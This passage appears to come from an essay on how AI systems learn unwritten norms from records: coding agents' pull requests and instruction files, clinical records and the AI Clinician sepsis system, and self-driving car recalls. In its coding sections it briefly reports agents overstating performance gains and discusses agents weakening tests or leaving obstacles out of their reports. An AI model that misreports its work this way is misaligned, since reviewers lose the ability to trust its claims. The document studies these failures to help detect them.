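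Some duplicates may also breach a norm, because a considerate contributor checks whether someone else is already working on the problem. But duplicates can arise when a developer starts several agents on one problem and keeps the best result, which breaks no norm. Some of the automated checks enforce a project's style, a norm the maintainers have made part of the written specification.

Other breaches aren't counted because someone fixes them before the merge. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made using the agent Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made in the same projects without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among those merged, 45.1% of the agent-assisted ones and 41.5% of the others needed revision.

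When developers revised agents' pull requests, they fixed bugs in 47.7% of cases, updated documentation in 29.0%, restructured code in 27.1% and improved style in 23.4%. A pull request could need more than one kind of revision. Given the overall revision rate, developers corrected the style of roughly one in ten of the agents' merged pull requests. Watanabe and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for human work, so the figures cannot show that agents are worse than humans at style.

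The contributions did look different at the start. The median description was 355 words long with an agent and 56 without. In a sample of merged pull requests, 39.9% of the agent-assisted ones had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the others. Many projects prefer one purpose per pull request, but the most common combinations were tests with a new feature, a bug fix or restructured code, and maintainers often want such tests.

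Projects gave no explanation for rejecting 64.1% of the 92 agent-assisted pull requests they turned down. Some of the reasons reviewers did give involved the kind of norm that tests miss. One agent had bypassed the project's own method of storing data, and another had written code for something the project's existing themes could already do.

Norms therefore account for a small share of the recorded reasons agents' pull requests fail, but probably a much larger share of maintainers' objections to working code they have read.

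### What a merge reveals about the code

A developer might try to teach agents these norms by training them on which pull requests were merged. That would work well if each merge meant that a maintainer had checked the code against the project's standards.

Often there is no record that anyone read the agent's code before it was merged. In the part of AIDev that Russo analysed, developers or automated systems merged 57.7% of the successful agent pull requests within six minutes. Agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes, without a recorded review or comment, about three times as often as human ones in the same projects. Sometimes the developer who started the agent also merges its work, and may have read the code carefully beforehand without leaving a record.

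The outcome also depends heavily on the project. Russo compared how long agents' and people's pull requests waited for a decision in 280 projects. The variation between projects was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's. Rejection rates showed a similar pattern. A model trained on merges pooled across projects could easily learn a lenient project's habits as a general standard of good code.

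*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether merged code did what the agent had promised, using 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Projects accepted between 31% and 37% of pull requests from agents with a poor record or none in that project, and about 70% from agents with a good record. The acceptance rate also rose from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests that the project had previously merged. Pull requests that included tests were accepted no more often than those without.

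The researchers then ran 30 of the merged changes. By their standard, 18 delivered the promised improvement, three delivered less than the agent had claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover.

People trust contributors they know, which saves a great deal of time. This trust becomes a bad habit if nobody checks a claim that a short measurement would refute. A model trained to predict merges would learn both the sensible trust and the habit of skipping such checks.

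Qi and colleagues did find one difference in the code itself. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged changes, compared with 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within projects and within agents. Maintainers may prefer changes that replace old code to changes that add new code on top of it, though Qi and colleagues did not ask them.

### Pointing an agent to code that already exists

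Review comments are better evidence of norms than merges, because they can show what the reviewer wanted. In one case, an agent edited swapParent.ts, and the reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often review comments on agents' pull requests mention parts of the project outside the change. A program searched 92,042 comments for the names of functions, files and other items that existed in the project but lay outside the change, and found one in 6.5% of them. Looking up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size produced matches in only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments, so few of the original matches were coincidences.

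The program misses many references and sometimes flags a comment wrongly. Correcting for its estimated error rates would put the real share at about 9%. Not all of these references are instructions to reuse something. Judges reviewed a sample from agents' pull requests and found that 68% directed the contributor to the item, for example to use, follow or update it.

Farrag expected reviewers to point out existing code more often in larger projects, because an agent sees a smaller fraction of the code in them. They did, and each tenfold increase in the number of code files multiplied the odds of such a comment by 1.35. If the agent's limited view was the cause, the increase should have been steeper for agents than for people who work on the project.

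The evidence for that is weak. When Farrag fitted the two groups separately in projects that had comments on both, the odds rose by a factor of 1.40 for agents' pull requests and 1.41 for people's. A planned comparison that adjusted for differences between projects found a slightly steeper rise for agents, but adding the date and type of agent removed the difference. Large projects may simply have more helper functions for reviewers to mention.

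This comparison shows how steeply the comments increase with a project's size, but it does not establish whether agents need such reminders more often overall. The raw frequencies could not settle that either, because the program found 59% of the references on agents' pull requests and only 39% of those on people's. Many of the agents also worked for a developer who knew the project and could have pointed out the existing code before anyone else saw the change. However, Farrag cites an analysis by Huang and colleagues of one Python project, crewAI, which found that agents often ignored opportunities to reuse code.

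Agents may also neglect duties that no reviewer mentions. When programmers change how a function behaves, colleagues expect them to update or remove tests of the old behaviour. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that the new tests agents wrote resembled those of developers in the same project, and detected no difference in how well they covered the changed code. But pull requests made with agents were less likely to modify or delete existing tests. The paper suggests that teams ask for this upkeep explicitly. An evaluation that looks only at the code an agent has added would miss the problem.

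### Learning from changes that the project accepted

A new programmer learns much of this by reading earlier changes and having their own work corrected. *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a similar introduction to a project. The project was an internal one for training AI systems by reinforcement learning, and experts had reviewed and approved every change to it.

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, worked through 24 past changes. For each one, it received the project as it stood at the time and a description of what the change should achieve, with no hint of which files to edit. After the agent made its own attempt, the researchers showed it the change that the project had accepted. The agent then compared the two for differences in where the code went, how it worked, which existing functions it used and how it was written.

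Finally, the agent updated a document of notes. It could add a convention it had just discovered, correct a note that was partly right, or drop one that the accepted change contradicted. Topics included naming, existing helper functions, the boundaries between parts of the system, and how the maintainers liked to handle errors. The model itself did not change, so everything the agent had learned was in a document that a maintainer could read.

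The attempt matters because it shows what the agent gets wrong, much as DAgger does for a cloned policy. The correction is less precise than in DAgger, because the accepted change shows how an expert solved the original problem but not how that expert would have repaired the agent's attempt.

For the test, Li and colleagues chose seven changes that the project had made after the 24 used for learning. They compared an agent that had the notes with one that didn't. One measure was the overlap between the files that the agent edited and the files in the accepted change:

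overlap = files in both / files in either

If the agent edits files A, B and C, and the accepted change edited A, B and D, they share two of four files, an overlap of 50%. The researchers also measured how much longer the agent's change was than the accepted one. They built the notes either from all 24 changes or only from those in the same category as the test task, and processed the changes either one after another or in parallel.

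| How the agent built its notes | Overlap with notes | Overlap without | Extra length with notes | Extra length without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, all changes | 80% | 61% | 69% | 159% |
| In parallel, same category | 80% | 68% | 62% | 88% |
| In parallel, all changes | 81% | 72% | 80% | 106% |
| One after another, same category | 71% | 71% | 122% | 113% |

The largest gain in overlap was from 61% to 80%, in a setting where the agent also needed 21% fewer steps. Shorter code changes are encouraging, because an agent that doesn't know about a helper function has to write its own version.

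The agent without notes had the same seven tasks in every setting, yet its overlap ranged from 61% to 72%, which gives an idea of how much chance contributes. Averaged over the four settings, the overlap was 78% with notes and 68% without, so 10 points is a fairer estimate of the gain than 19. Even this is uncertain with only seven tasks. In one of them, the agent with notes edited exactly the right file and the other agent edited a completely different one, and a single result like that moves the average by 14 points.

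Two language models also compared the agents' changes side by side. In one of the better settings, they preferred the agent with notes for its logic in 50% of comparisons and the agent without notes in 25%. The agent with notes also did better at avoiding redundant code, by 54% to 41%. But the agent without notes won more often on code style, by 38% to 27%, and on changing the right parts of the code, by 41% to 25%. So the notes helped the agent navigate the project and reuse existing code, but did not make its code look more like the project's own.

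These measures reward similarity to the accepted change, so a different solution that the maintainers would have liked just as much would score lower. No maintainer reviewed the results. The method also treats every accepted change as correct. If the maintainers habitually skipped an important check, the agent might include it in its own attempt, then learn from the comparison to leave it out. A maintainer could find that instruction in the notes and delete it, but removing a habit stored in a neural network is much harder.

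Li and colleagues used only accepted changes. A rejected change with a reviewer's explanation could teach the agent more about why a convention exists and when it applies. A review comment such as "Use rootedParentOf util function" at least identifies the mistake, while the accepted version of the file might differ from the agent's in many ways, most of them unimportant.

### Writing the conventions down for agents

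A maintainer can also give the agent written instructions instead of examples, in a file such as AGENTS.md that the agent reads along with its task. According to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), more than 60,000 open-source projects contain such a file.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed the contents of such files. The median project gave its agents 818 words of instructions. Rules about code conventions and quality appeared in 74.4% of projects' instructions, and rules about building the software in 72.6%. Some rules state norms that most programmers would take for granted. Among projects with rules on writing tests, for example, 4.9% told agents not to weaken a test to make it pass.

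Projects also contradict each other. Of those with rules on code review, 7.0% asked the reviewer to check style and 7.7% asked the reviewer not to nitpick about it. An agent that learned one general norm from many projects would be wrong in some of them.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested whether the files help by having agents try to solve problems with no file, a file that a language model generated, or one that the project's developers wrote. According to the summary in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), generated files slightly lowered the success rate, developers' files slightly raised it, and costs rose by about 20%. Agents used a tool far more often if the file named it, so they were not ignoring the instructions. The researchers recommend omitting generated files for now.

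Generated files may help little because a language model writes them from the project's existing code and documents, which the agent could read directly. Developers can add information that these sources lack, such as a plan to remove an old helper function.

However, the experiment measured whether the agent solved the problem, and a file about conventions has another purpose. If the file tells agents to reuse the project's date function, an agent that obeys will pass the same tests as one that writes ten new lines, so the instruction will appear useless. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) has the same limitation. It ran two agents on tasks from real pull requests and compared three ways of supplying the instructions, but graded the results with the tests from those pull requests.

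*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) offers a more suitable benchmark. Its 121 tasks have tests for what the code does and separate checks for whether it follows the project's norms, so researchers can see whether instructions improve the code in ways that the tests miss. The paper also describes RepoNorm, a system that gathers a project's norms before an agent receives a task, so that different agents can use the same set.

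Merge rates could help too, despite their problems. Farrag cites work by Arabat and Sayagh in which adding an instruction file raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others. The contents of the file probably matter more than its presence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that narrow rules that prevent a known failure could be useful, and argues that the benefits of every permanent instruction should outweigh its drawbacks.

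Agents also break norms that are already in writing. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, which found that agents added mocks in 36% of the changes they made to tests, compared with 26% for other contributors. Mocks stand in for real components, such as databases. Tests that use mocks run quickly but can pass when the real component would fail. Hora and Robbes recommend adding guidance on mocks to agents' instruction files, but they checked only a few projects to see whether agents follow such guidance.

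### Reporting what blocked the work

Competent programmers are also expected to be frank about their work. Suppose a manager asks a programmer to update a shop's prices from a spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet is missing. The programmer should tell the manager, even though the request didn't mention missing files. If the programmer keeps the old prices and reports only that the shop's software is running, the manager may not realize that the prices weren't updated.

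A maintainer could state this duty in one sentence of an instruction file. If an agent then began to report missing files when it previously had not, it could probably already recognise such obstacles but had not treated reporting them as part of the task. Harry Collins would call this duty relational tacit knowledge, because it is easy to state once somebody notices that it is missing.

But an omission from a report is harder to notice than a duplicated function, because the code doesn't show what the report left out and the tests may all pass. *Testing with Coding Agents* suggests that agents report which existing tests exercise the changed code and whether they updated them, so that reviewers can spot neglected tests. To check whether an agent reports obstacles, a tester has to know what went wrong, and the surest way is to create the obstacle by removing a file the agent needs before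 it starts.

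## Medicine: what clinical records teach and what they conceal

Doctors give the care that guidelines recommend 55% to 60% of the time, according to large studies across many specialties cited by Kaul and Khurshid (2026) in *Position*. Some departures come from ignorance or outdated training, and others are deliberate. Hospital records contain both kinds, usually with nothing to distinguish them, and an AI system trained on the records learns from both.

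### The reasons doctors give

*Improving medical decision making* (Arts, 2016) reviewed the literature on why doctors knowingly depart from guidelines. Some of their reasons were valid, for example that the patient did not want the treatment or had a condition that ruled it out.

Cancer specialists agree on treatments in meetings called tumour boards, so their departures from guidelines are easier to count. *Guideline adherence and implementation of tumor board therapy recommendations* covers 732 recommendations for gastrointestinal cancers, of which 16% departed from the guidelines. About half of these departures were because the patient was joining a clinical trial, and about a quarter were because the patient had other illnesses. Only 3% were because of the patient's wishes. *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions* instead compares the treatment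 patients received with the board's advice, in 3,815 cases from three other boards. The treatment differed from the advice in 8.3% of cases, and the most common reason, at 36.5%, was the patient's wish. The different cancers may explain some of this contrast, but patients probably also had more chance to object after the meeting.

In general practice, the usual difficulty is treating a patient with several diseases. Most guidelines address one disease at a time (*Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*). *Contexts and mechanisms relevant to General Practitioner (GP) based interventions* collects accounts from general practitioners, who told researchers that the trials behind the guidelines often leave out older patients and those with several diseases, and that following every recommendation would mean too many drugs. The doctor who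 decides against another blood pressure drug for a frail 88-year-old faces this difficulty.

Other reasons are harder to assess. In *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria*, a worldwide survey on chronic hives, 339 doctors said they did not follow a guideline or departed from the one they used. The most common reason, given by 44% of them, was that they relied more on their own experience. This could reflect tacit knowledge or a reluctance to change. Kaul and Khurshid also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues, which found that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when they treat their own relatives. They suggest that doctors take a more personal approach then. Relatives might also find it easier to get a treatment that the doctor would refuse a stranger.

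### A bad habit that researchers can count

Antibiotics do nothing against viruses, yet doctors often prescribe them for viral infections. *Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory illnesses in outpatient settings* (Santiago, Devinney and colleagues, 2026) linked pharmacy records to 3.5 million visits in New York City for respiratory illnesses that do not call for an antibiotic. Patients still obtained one after 5.1% of the visits, and after 25.5% of those for bronchitis or bronchiolitis. Prescribers aged 65 or over were about two and a half times as likely to prescribe one as those under 35, and the rate in Staten Island was more than twice Manhattan's. These comparisons do not adjust for differences between patients, but they suggest that habit and local custom play a part.

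If prescribing antibiotics for these illnesses is a bad habit, doctors should do it less when they have to defend it. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes a computer prompt that tests this. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, the prompt summarised the guideline and asked for a written justification, which colleagues could see in the patient's record. If the doctor wrote nothing, the record would state that no justification was given. The prompt did not appear for patients whose chronic conditions exempted them from the guideline, so the designers had allowed for some justified deviations.

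In a trial by Meeker and colleagues, doctors who had to justify their prescriptions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing from 23.2% to 5.2%, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. Emails comparing doctors with the best performers cut it from 19.9% to 3.7%. But the rate also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, so requiring a justification explains only about 7 points of the 18-point drop. In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate fell just as far, but the researchers could not link the fall to any of the interventions. Doctors may prescribe more carefully whenever they know their prescriptions are being monitored.

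A learner might filter out bad habits by copying only what most doctors do. This would work for bronchitis, because three-quarters of the visits ended without an antibiotic. It would fail for stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, because the learner would also withhold anticoagulants from patients who should have them. Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, examined the records of Dutch general practices. At the start of the study, 80% of patients in the control group had a high enough risk of stroke for the guideline to recommend an anticoagulant, but only 40% of patients were taking one. Some of the others will have had good reasons, such as a previous major bleed, but for most patients at this level of risk the benefit greatly outweighs the danger of bleeding.

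### The AI Clinician

Records also show what happened to the patient, which is a better guide for a learner than how common a treatment is. Without treating anyone, a researcher can use past decisions as demonstrations, look for the ones that patients tended to survive, and estimate how well a new policy would have done.

The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluid through a drip and, if blood pressure stays too low, add drugs called vasopressors to raise it. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally aimed for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg and gave at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight before starting vasopressors. Doctors increasingly doubt that one target suits everyone and still disagree about how to balance fluid against vasopressors. Over 40%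 of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital.

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a system that suggests doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that they trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. The system divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states based on the patient's condition.

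Behavioural cloning would have copied the usual dose for each state. The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning instead, which looks for the dose with the best expected result. In its simplest form, the calculation gives each state s a value V(s), where survival counts as 1 and death as 0:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of patients in state s given dose a who were in state s′ four hours later. The policy picks the dose whose next states have the highest average value. If the probabilities are right, V(s) is a patient's chance of survival under the best available treatment.

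The researchers tested the policy on patient records they had held back from training. Mortality in hospital and at 90 days was significantly lower when doctors happened to have given the doses the system would have suggested. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a 2020 review, cited this as a sign that such systems could draw on many times more experience than a doctor gains in a lifetime.

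### How records can make a good drug look deadly

Suppose 2,000 patients have sepsis, and half of them are much sicker than the rest. A high dose of a vasopressor lowers the death rate from 10% to 8% among the less sick, and from 50% to 40% among the sicker. Doctors don't know these figures, but they sensibly give the high dose mostly to the sicker patients.

| | High dose | Deaths | Low dose | Deaths |
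|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 100 | 8 (8%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Sicker | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Everyone | 900 | 328 (36%) | 1,100 | 190 (17%) |

The high dose helps both groups, yet patients who received it died twice as often. Severity confounds the comparison because it affects both the dose and the outcome, so the records mix the effect of the dose with the effect of being very ill.

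A system that learned from the bottom row and always recommended the low dose would raise the overall death rate from 26% to 30% if doctors followed it. Yet it would appear to save many lives if it were judged by comparing patients whose doctors happened to agree with it, of whom 17% died, with the others, of whom 36% died.

The AI Clinician tried to adjust for severity by sorting patients into 750 states, each meant to group patients who were about equally ill. In the table, comparing patients within each row does make the high dose look better. But this correction works only as well as the record measures severity. Suppose a blood test classifies 80% of patients correctly, whatever dose they receive. Among patients the test marks as sicker, 39% die on the high dose and 29% on the low dose. Among those it marks as less sick, 29% die on the high dose and 12% on the low dose. A drug that helps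 everyone still looks harmful in both groups, even after adjustment for a fairly good measure of severity.

The same problem affects another common way of judging these systems. Raghu and colleagues built an earlier system for sepsis and plotted patients' estimated mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose doctors gave. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that mortality was lowest where there was no gap. This pattern doesn't establish that the recommendations were good. The patients who received far more than a moderate dose were probably the sickest, so a system that recommended a moderate dose to everyone could produce a similar plot.

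Researchers can try to avoid these comparisons by counting only the patients whose doctors made the same choices as the new policy throughout, with extra weight for those whose treatment was unusual. But a three-day stay contains 18 four-hour blocks. If doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time, and each block is independent, the share of patients whose whole treatment matches is

0.7¹⁸ ≈ 0.0016

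or about 28 of the 17,083. The estimate of how many lives the policy would save then depends on those 28 people. They are also likely to be unusual, because it is easier to match a policy for three days with a patient who needs hardly any treatment.

In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave no vasopressors about 85% of the time, and about 25% of the time they gave neither fluid nor vasopressors. The learned policies withheld both less often than the doctors did. The records alone cannot establish whether the doctors were too passive or had seen that the patients were better off without either.

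### What followed the AI Clinician

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still called evaluation a severe challenge for systems that learn to treat sepsis, because doctors understand so little about the condition. It is hard to judge both a treatment while the system is learning and the policy that results.

Later research also uses methods other than reinforcement learning. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, covers systems that forecast how much fluid a patient will need, systems that estimate whether more fluid would help, and systems that recommend a series of doses. The last group now includes causal methods, which try to estimate what would have happened to the same patient on a different dose. These methods address the right question, but they usually have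 to assume the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

Kaul and Khurshid propose a better test, in which a model predicts the results of completed randomised trials. In such a trial, chance decides who gets the high dose, so the sicker patients are evenly divided between the groups. A model that has mistaken the effect of severe illness for the effect of the drug should therefore predict the wrong result. No patient has to follow the model's advice, but the model must not have seen the trial's results in training.

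### What the record leaves out

An experienced doctor may raise a dose because the patient's skin has turned cold and blotchy, but record only the new dose. When records omit such signs of severity, a drug can look harmful because sicker patients received more of it.

Even routine steps can go unrecorded. *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals’ response* examined how Dutch professionals handled suspected child abuse. Their guideline included weighing the factors that put a child at risk or protect the child. This step almost never appeared in the records, but all 49 survey respondents said they did it. They may have done it without writing it down, or they may have told the researchers what sounded right. In either case, a system trained on these records would learn to skip the assessment.

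A decision not to treat often leaves no trace, as with the second blood pressure drug. Even when the record shows that doctors departed from the advice, the reason may be missing. In the tumour board study of 3,815 cases, the records did not explain 10.2% of the departures.

Asking doctors for their reasons does not always help. Arts and colleagues built software that displayed a notification whenever a patient's treatment for atrial fibrillation differed from the guideline, and some of the doctors could dismiss the advice only by typing a reason. Unlike the antibiotic prompt, the notification could stay in a corner of the screen while the doctor continued the consultation. Doctors opened 188 of the 3,848 notifications displayed over the whole trial. Those who had to give reasons declined the advice five times. The trial had set out to collect such reasons, but only one of the five was usable.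 The other four were irrelevant to the guideline or concerned the software's failure to detect that the patient was already taking warfarin, an anticoagulant.

Scotland's simpler solution was to let general practices exempt a patient from a standard of care by recording a code. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* lists the permitted reasons. "Unsuitable" covered extreme frailty, terminal illness and patients already on the highest dose they could tolerate. "Informed dissent" covered patients who refused. With such codes, a learner could tell the frail 88-year-old from a patient whose doctor had forgotten the drug. But the scheme rewarded practices for meeting the standards, which gave them a motive to exempt patients who would have lowered their results. A code also conveys much less than a doctor's account of why this patient would probably fall.

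### Inferring what intensive-care doctors are trying to do

The AI Clinician's designers chose survival as the goal. Yu and Huang instead tried inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis, which infers doctors' goals from their decisions. Their reward combines the factors that matter most for mortality with the main indicators in existing sepsis guidelines. Unlike a reward for survival alone, it can score a dose before anyone knows whether the patient will live.

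But including the guidelines makes the result harder to interpret. If the final reward favours a blood pressure above 65 mmHg, this might be because doctors aim for it or because the researchers included it. To learn what doctors value beyond the guideline, a researcher would want to identify the parts of the reward that are not in the guideline and check whether doctors recognise them.

Some of those parts may have little to do with survival. *New horizons in clinical practice guidelines for use with older people* notes that older patients may care more about comfort or what they can still do. Suppose a doctor stops raising the vasopressor dose for a dying patient who has asked for no more aggressive treatment. A system that rewards only survival will count this as a mistake, and an inverse method with no feature for the patient's wishes will treat it as noise.

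A hospital might also want to know the unwritten ceiling on a dose, the amount experienced doctors will not exceed even if the patient's blood pressure is still low. Constraint inference can find this ceiling only if doctors pursuing the goal alone would have exceeded it. To judge that, the researcher has to estimate how much good a higher dose would have done, often from the same confounded records. If those records make high doses look deadly, the method would miss a real ceiling, because it would predict that doctors who only wanted patients to live would avoid those doses anyway.

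Clinicians could check any ceiling a method found. Researchers might show them pairs of similar patients, one with a dose just below the ceiling and one just above it, and ask whether they would increase the dose and why. If they said the hospital's protocol required a consultant's signature at that point, the ceiling would reflect an administrative rule.

### Language models know guidelines better than they apply them

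Language models learn medicine mainly from text, which includes many guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use these guidelines. It took 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and used a language model to write a conversation to fit each one. In one task, the conversation contained the recommendation, and the tested model had to recognise it and name the guideline it came from. In the other, the recommended response was removed, and the model had to continue the conversation. A second language model then judged whether the continuation followed the guideline. The table shows five of the eight models.

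| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 13% | 50% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71% | 5% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 8% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 5% | 22% |

Llama 3 8B recognised recommendations as often as GPT-5 but followed them only about a third as often. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, was the worst of the eight models at recognising them but the third best at following them. Gilbert Ryle described a similar gap in a chess player who knew the maxims but could not apply them.

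Recognising written advice is easier than producing it, so some gap between the two tasks was inevitable. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But good judgement is unlikely to explain the low scores, because each conversation described a patient to whom the recommendation applied. The 56 clinicians who reviewed conversations found over 99% of them suitable and agreed substantially with the judge's scores.

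For the same reason, a model that always followed the guidelines would get full marks, so the benchmark cannot reward knowing when to depart from them.

### Where following the guideline goes wrong

Kaul and Khurshid illustrate the danger with a published case. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen ankles, low potassium and an unsteady walk, and she often didn't take her pills. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. Another, furosemide, was treating the swelling but lowering her potassium further. This is a prescribing cascade, in which a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a disease and prescribes another drug to treat it.

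Her doctor replaced the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and switched another drug from a twice-daily to a once-daily version. OpenEvidence, a service that bases its answers on medical literature and guidelines, recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs. Two versions of ChatGPT for medical use also missed the cascade, but they recognised that her difficulty with taking pills mattered.

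One case is weak evidence, particularly because doctors tend to publish their successes, but it shows why a guideline for heart failure can mislead. While the recommendation fits the disease, the right decision for this patient depends on the order in which she received her drugs. A guideline would need an enormous number of branches to cover every such history.

Kaul and Khurshid argue that guidelines set generic professional standards and were never meant to describe the best treatment for an individual. They want developers to train models on what happened to real patients and to judge the models by how well they capture the effects of treatment. Hardly anyone does this now. Of 4,609 published evaluations of language models in medicine, 789 dealt with treatment in some way, and 89% of those used guidelines or human opinions as the right answer. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment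 that relied on real outcomes.

Some smaller models do train on doctors' decisions and their results. They process the sequence of events in a patient's electronic record, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and discharges, instead of text. A model that learns to predict the next event also learns what doctors tend to order, including antibiotics for bronchitis, so it resembles a cloned policy. These were the only general medical models in Kaul and Khurshid's survey that were trained on treatments together with their outcomes.

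When doctors are asked to write down what a good answer should contain, as an alternative to learning from records, they often seem to restate guidelines and leave out the judgement that leads them to depart from them. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional benchmark has 1,135 criteria written by clinicians. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions came directly from a guideline or a similar authority. In practice, only 55% to 60% of care follows guidelines, although the two figures measure different things.

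Outcomes are also an imperfect standard. Randomised trials measure average effects, and they often exclude the frail patients for whom guidelines work worst. A good decision can also turn out badly. If the 88-year-old has a stroke a month after her doctor decides against another drug, the stroke does not show that the decision was wrong. A patient's refusal deserves respect whatever happens next.

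### Guidelines as a floor

Guidelines may still be the best minimum standard available. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which cancer patients who received the recommended treatment lived longer. This evidence has the same weakness as the sepsis records, but here it makes the guidelines look better. Doctors often depart from a guideline because the patient has other serious illnesses, so the patients who received the recommended treatment were probably healthier to begin with. The case for using a guideline as a minimum standard is stronger where its recommendation rests on randomised trials, and where many doctors neglect it.

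A guideline is also useful because it gives everyone the same reference point. Unell and colleagues tested whether models could find the recommended treatment for lung cancer. To establish the right answers, 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours tracing 121 patients through the guideline's decision tree. The researchers didn't use the treatments patients had actually received, because those also reflected patients' preferences, the drugs in stock and the hospital's habits. The test scores the route through the tree as well as the final treatment, so it can show when a model reached the right treatment through faulty reasoning.

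A floor of this kind can allow departures. German doctors are not legally bound by guidelines, but *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* strongly advises them to document why they depart from one, since an unexplained departure could make them liable. Developers could likewise require a model to identify the recommendation and, if it advised something else, to cite the facts about the patient that justified the change. For the 88-year-old, those might be two recent falls and a low blood pressure reading when she stood up, which another doctor could check before agreeing to leave the drug out.

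## Self-driving cars on public roads: incidents, recalls and the legal standard

Self-driving cars on public roads meet situations that nobody designed as a test, including some in which a good driver would break a rule. Incident reports can show that a car failed, or that a company chose a certain behaviour, but they seldom show how the car came to behave that way. For example, a bystander's video of a car rolling through a stop sign would not show whether an engineer programmed the car to do so or the car learned it from recordings of people driving.

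Recall reports are more informative because they can give a cause that no outsider could observe, although the manufacturer decides how much to explain. Manufacturers in the United States file them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For a self-driving car, a recall usually means a software update.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign, see that nobody is coming and roll through. In October 2020, Tesla released a feature that did the same, as part of a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car would roll through only if it met seven conditions:

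- The feature was switched on in the car's settings.
- Every road into the junction had a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph, or about 2.5 metres per second.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had a good enough view as it approached.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

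Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. This behaviour was programmed, and the list looks like an attempt to specify when not stopping is justified, since it describes junctions where stopping seems to serve no purpose.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop feature, then decided to recall 53,822 cars to disable it. The report describes the decision as voluntary, so NHTSA did not formally rule that rolling stops were a defect. The stated reason for the recall was that entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature.

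A full stop at a stop sign gives a driver a second chance to notice a cyclist. Tesla's conditions for a rolling stop depended on what the car had detected, so a car that failed to detect a cyclist would roll through just when stopping would have helped most. A rolling stop also saves only a few seconds, while a driver who refuses to pass a stopped van may block the street for half an hour. A rolling stop therefore seems closer to a bad habit. Plenty of competent drivers would disagree, and those who roll through stop signs would say that it harms nobody when the junction is empty.

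A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars for unsafe behaviour, including failure to stop completely (Fortune, 2023). Tesla had already promised to disable the original feature, so the later failures may have had a different cause, either learned or programmed.

### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to be known for their caution. One regular passenger in San Francisco spent several minutes in a Waymo stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the cars had become less cautious by late 2025. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

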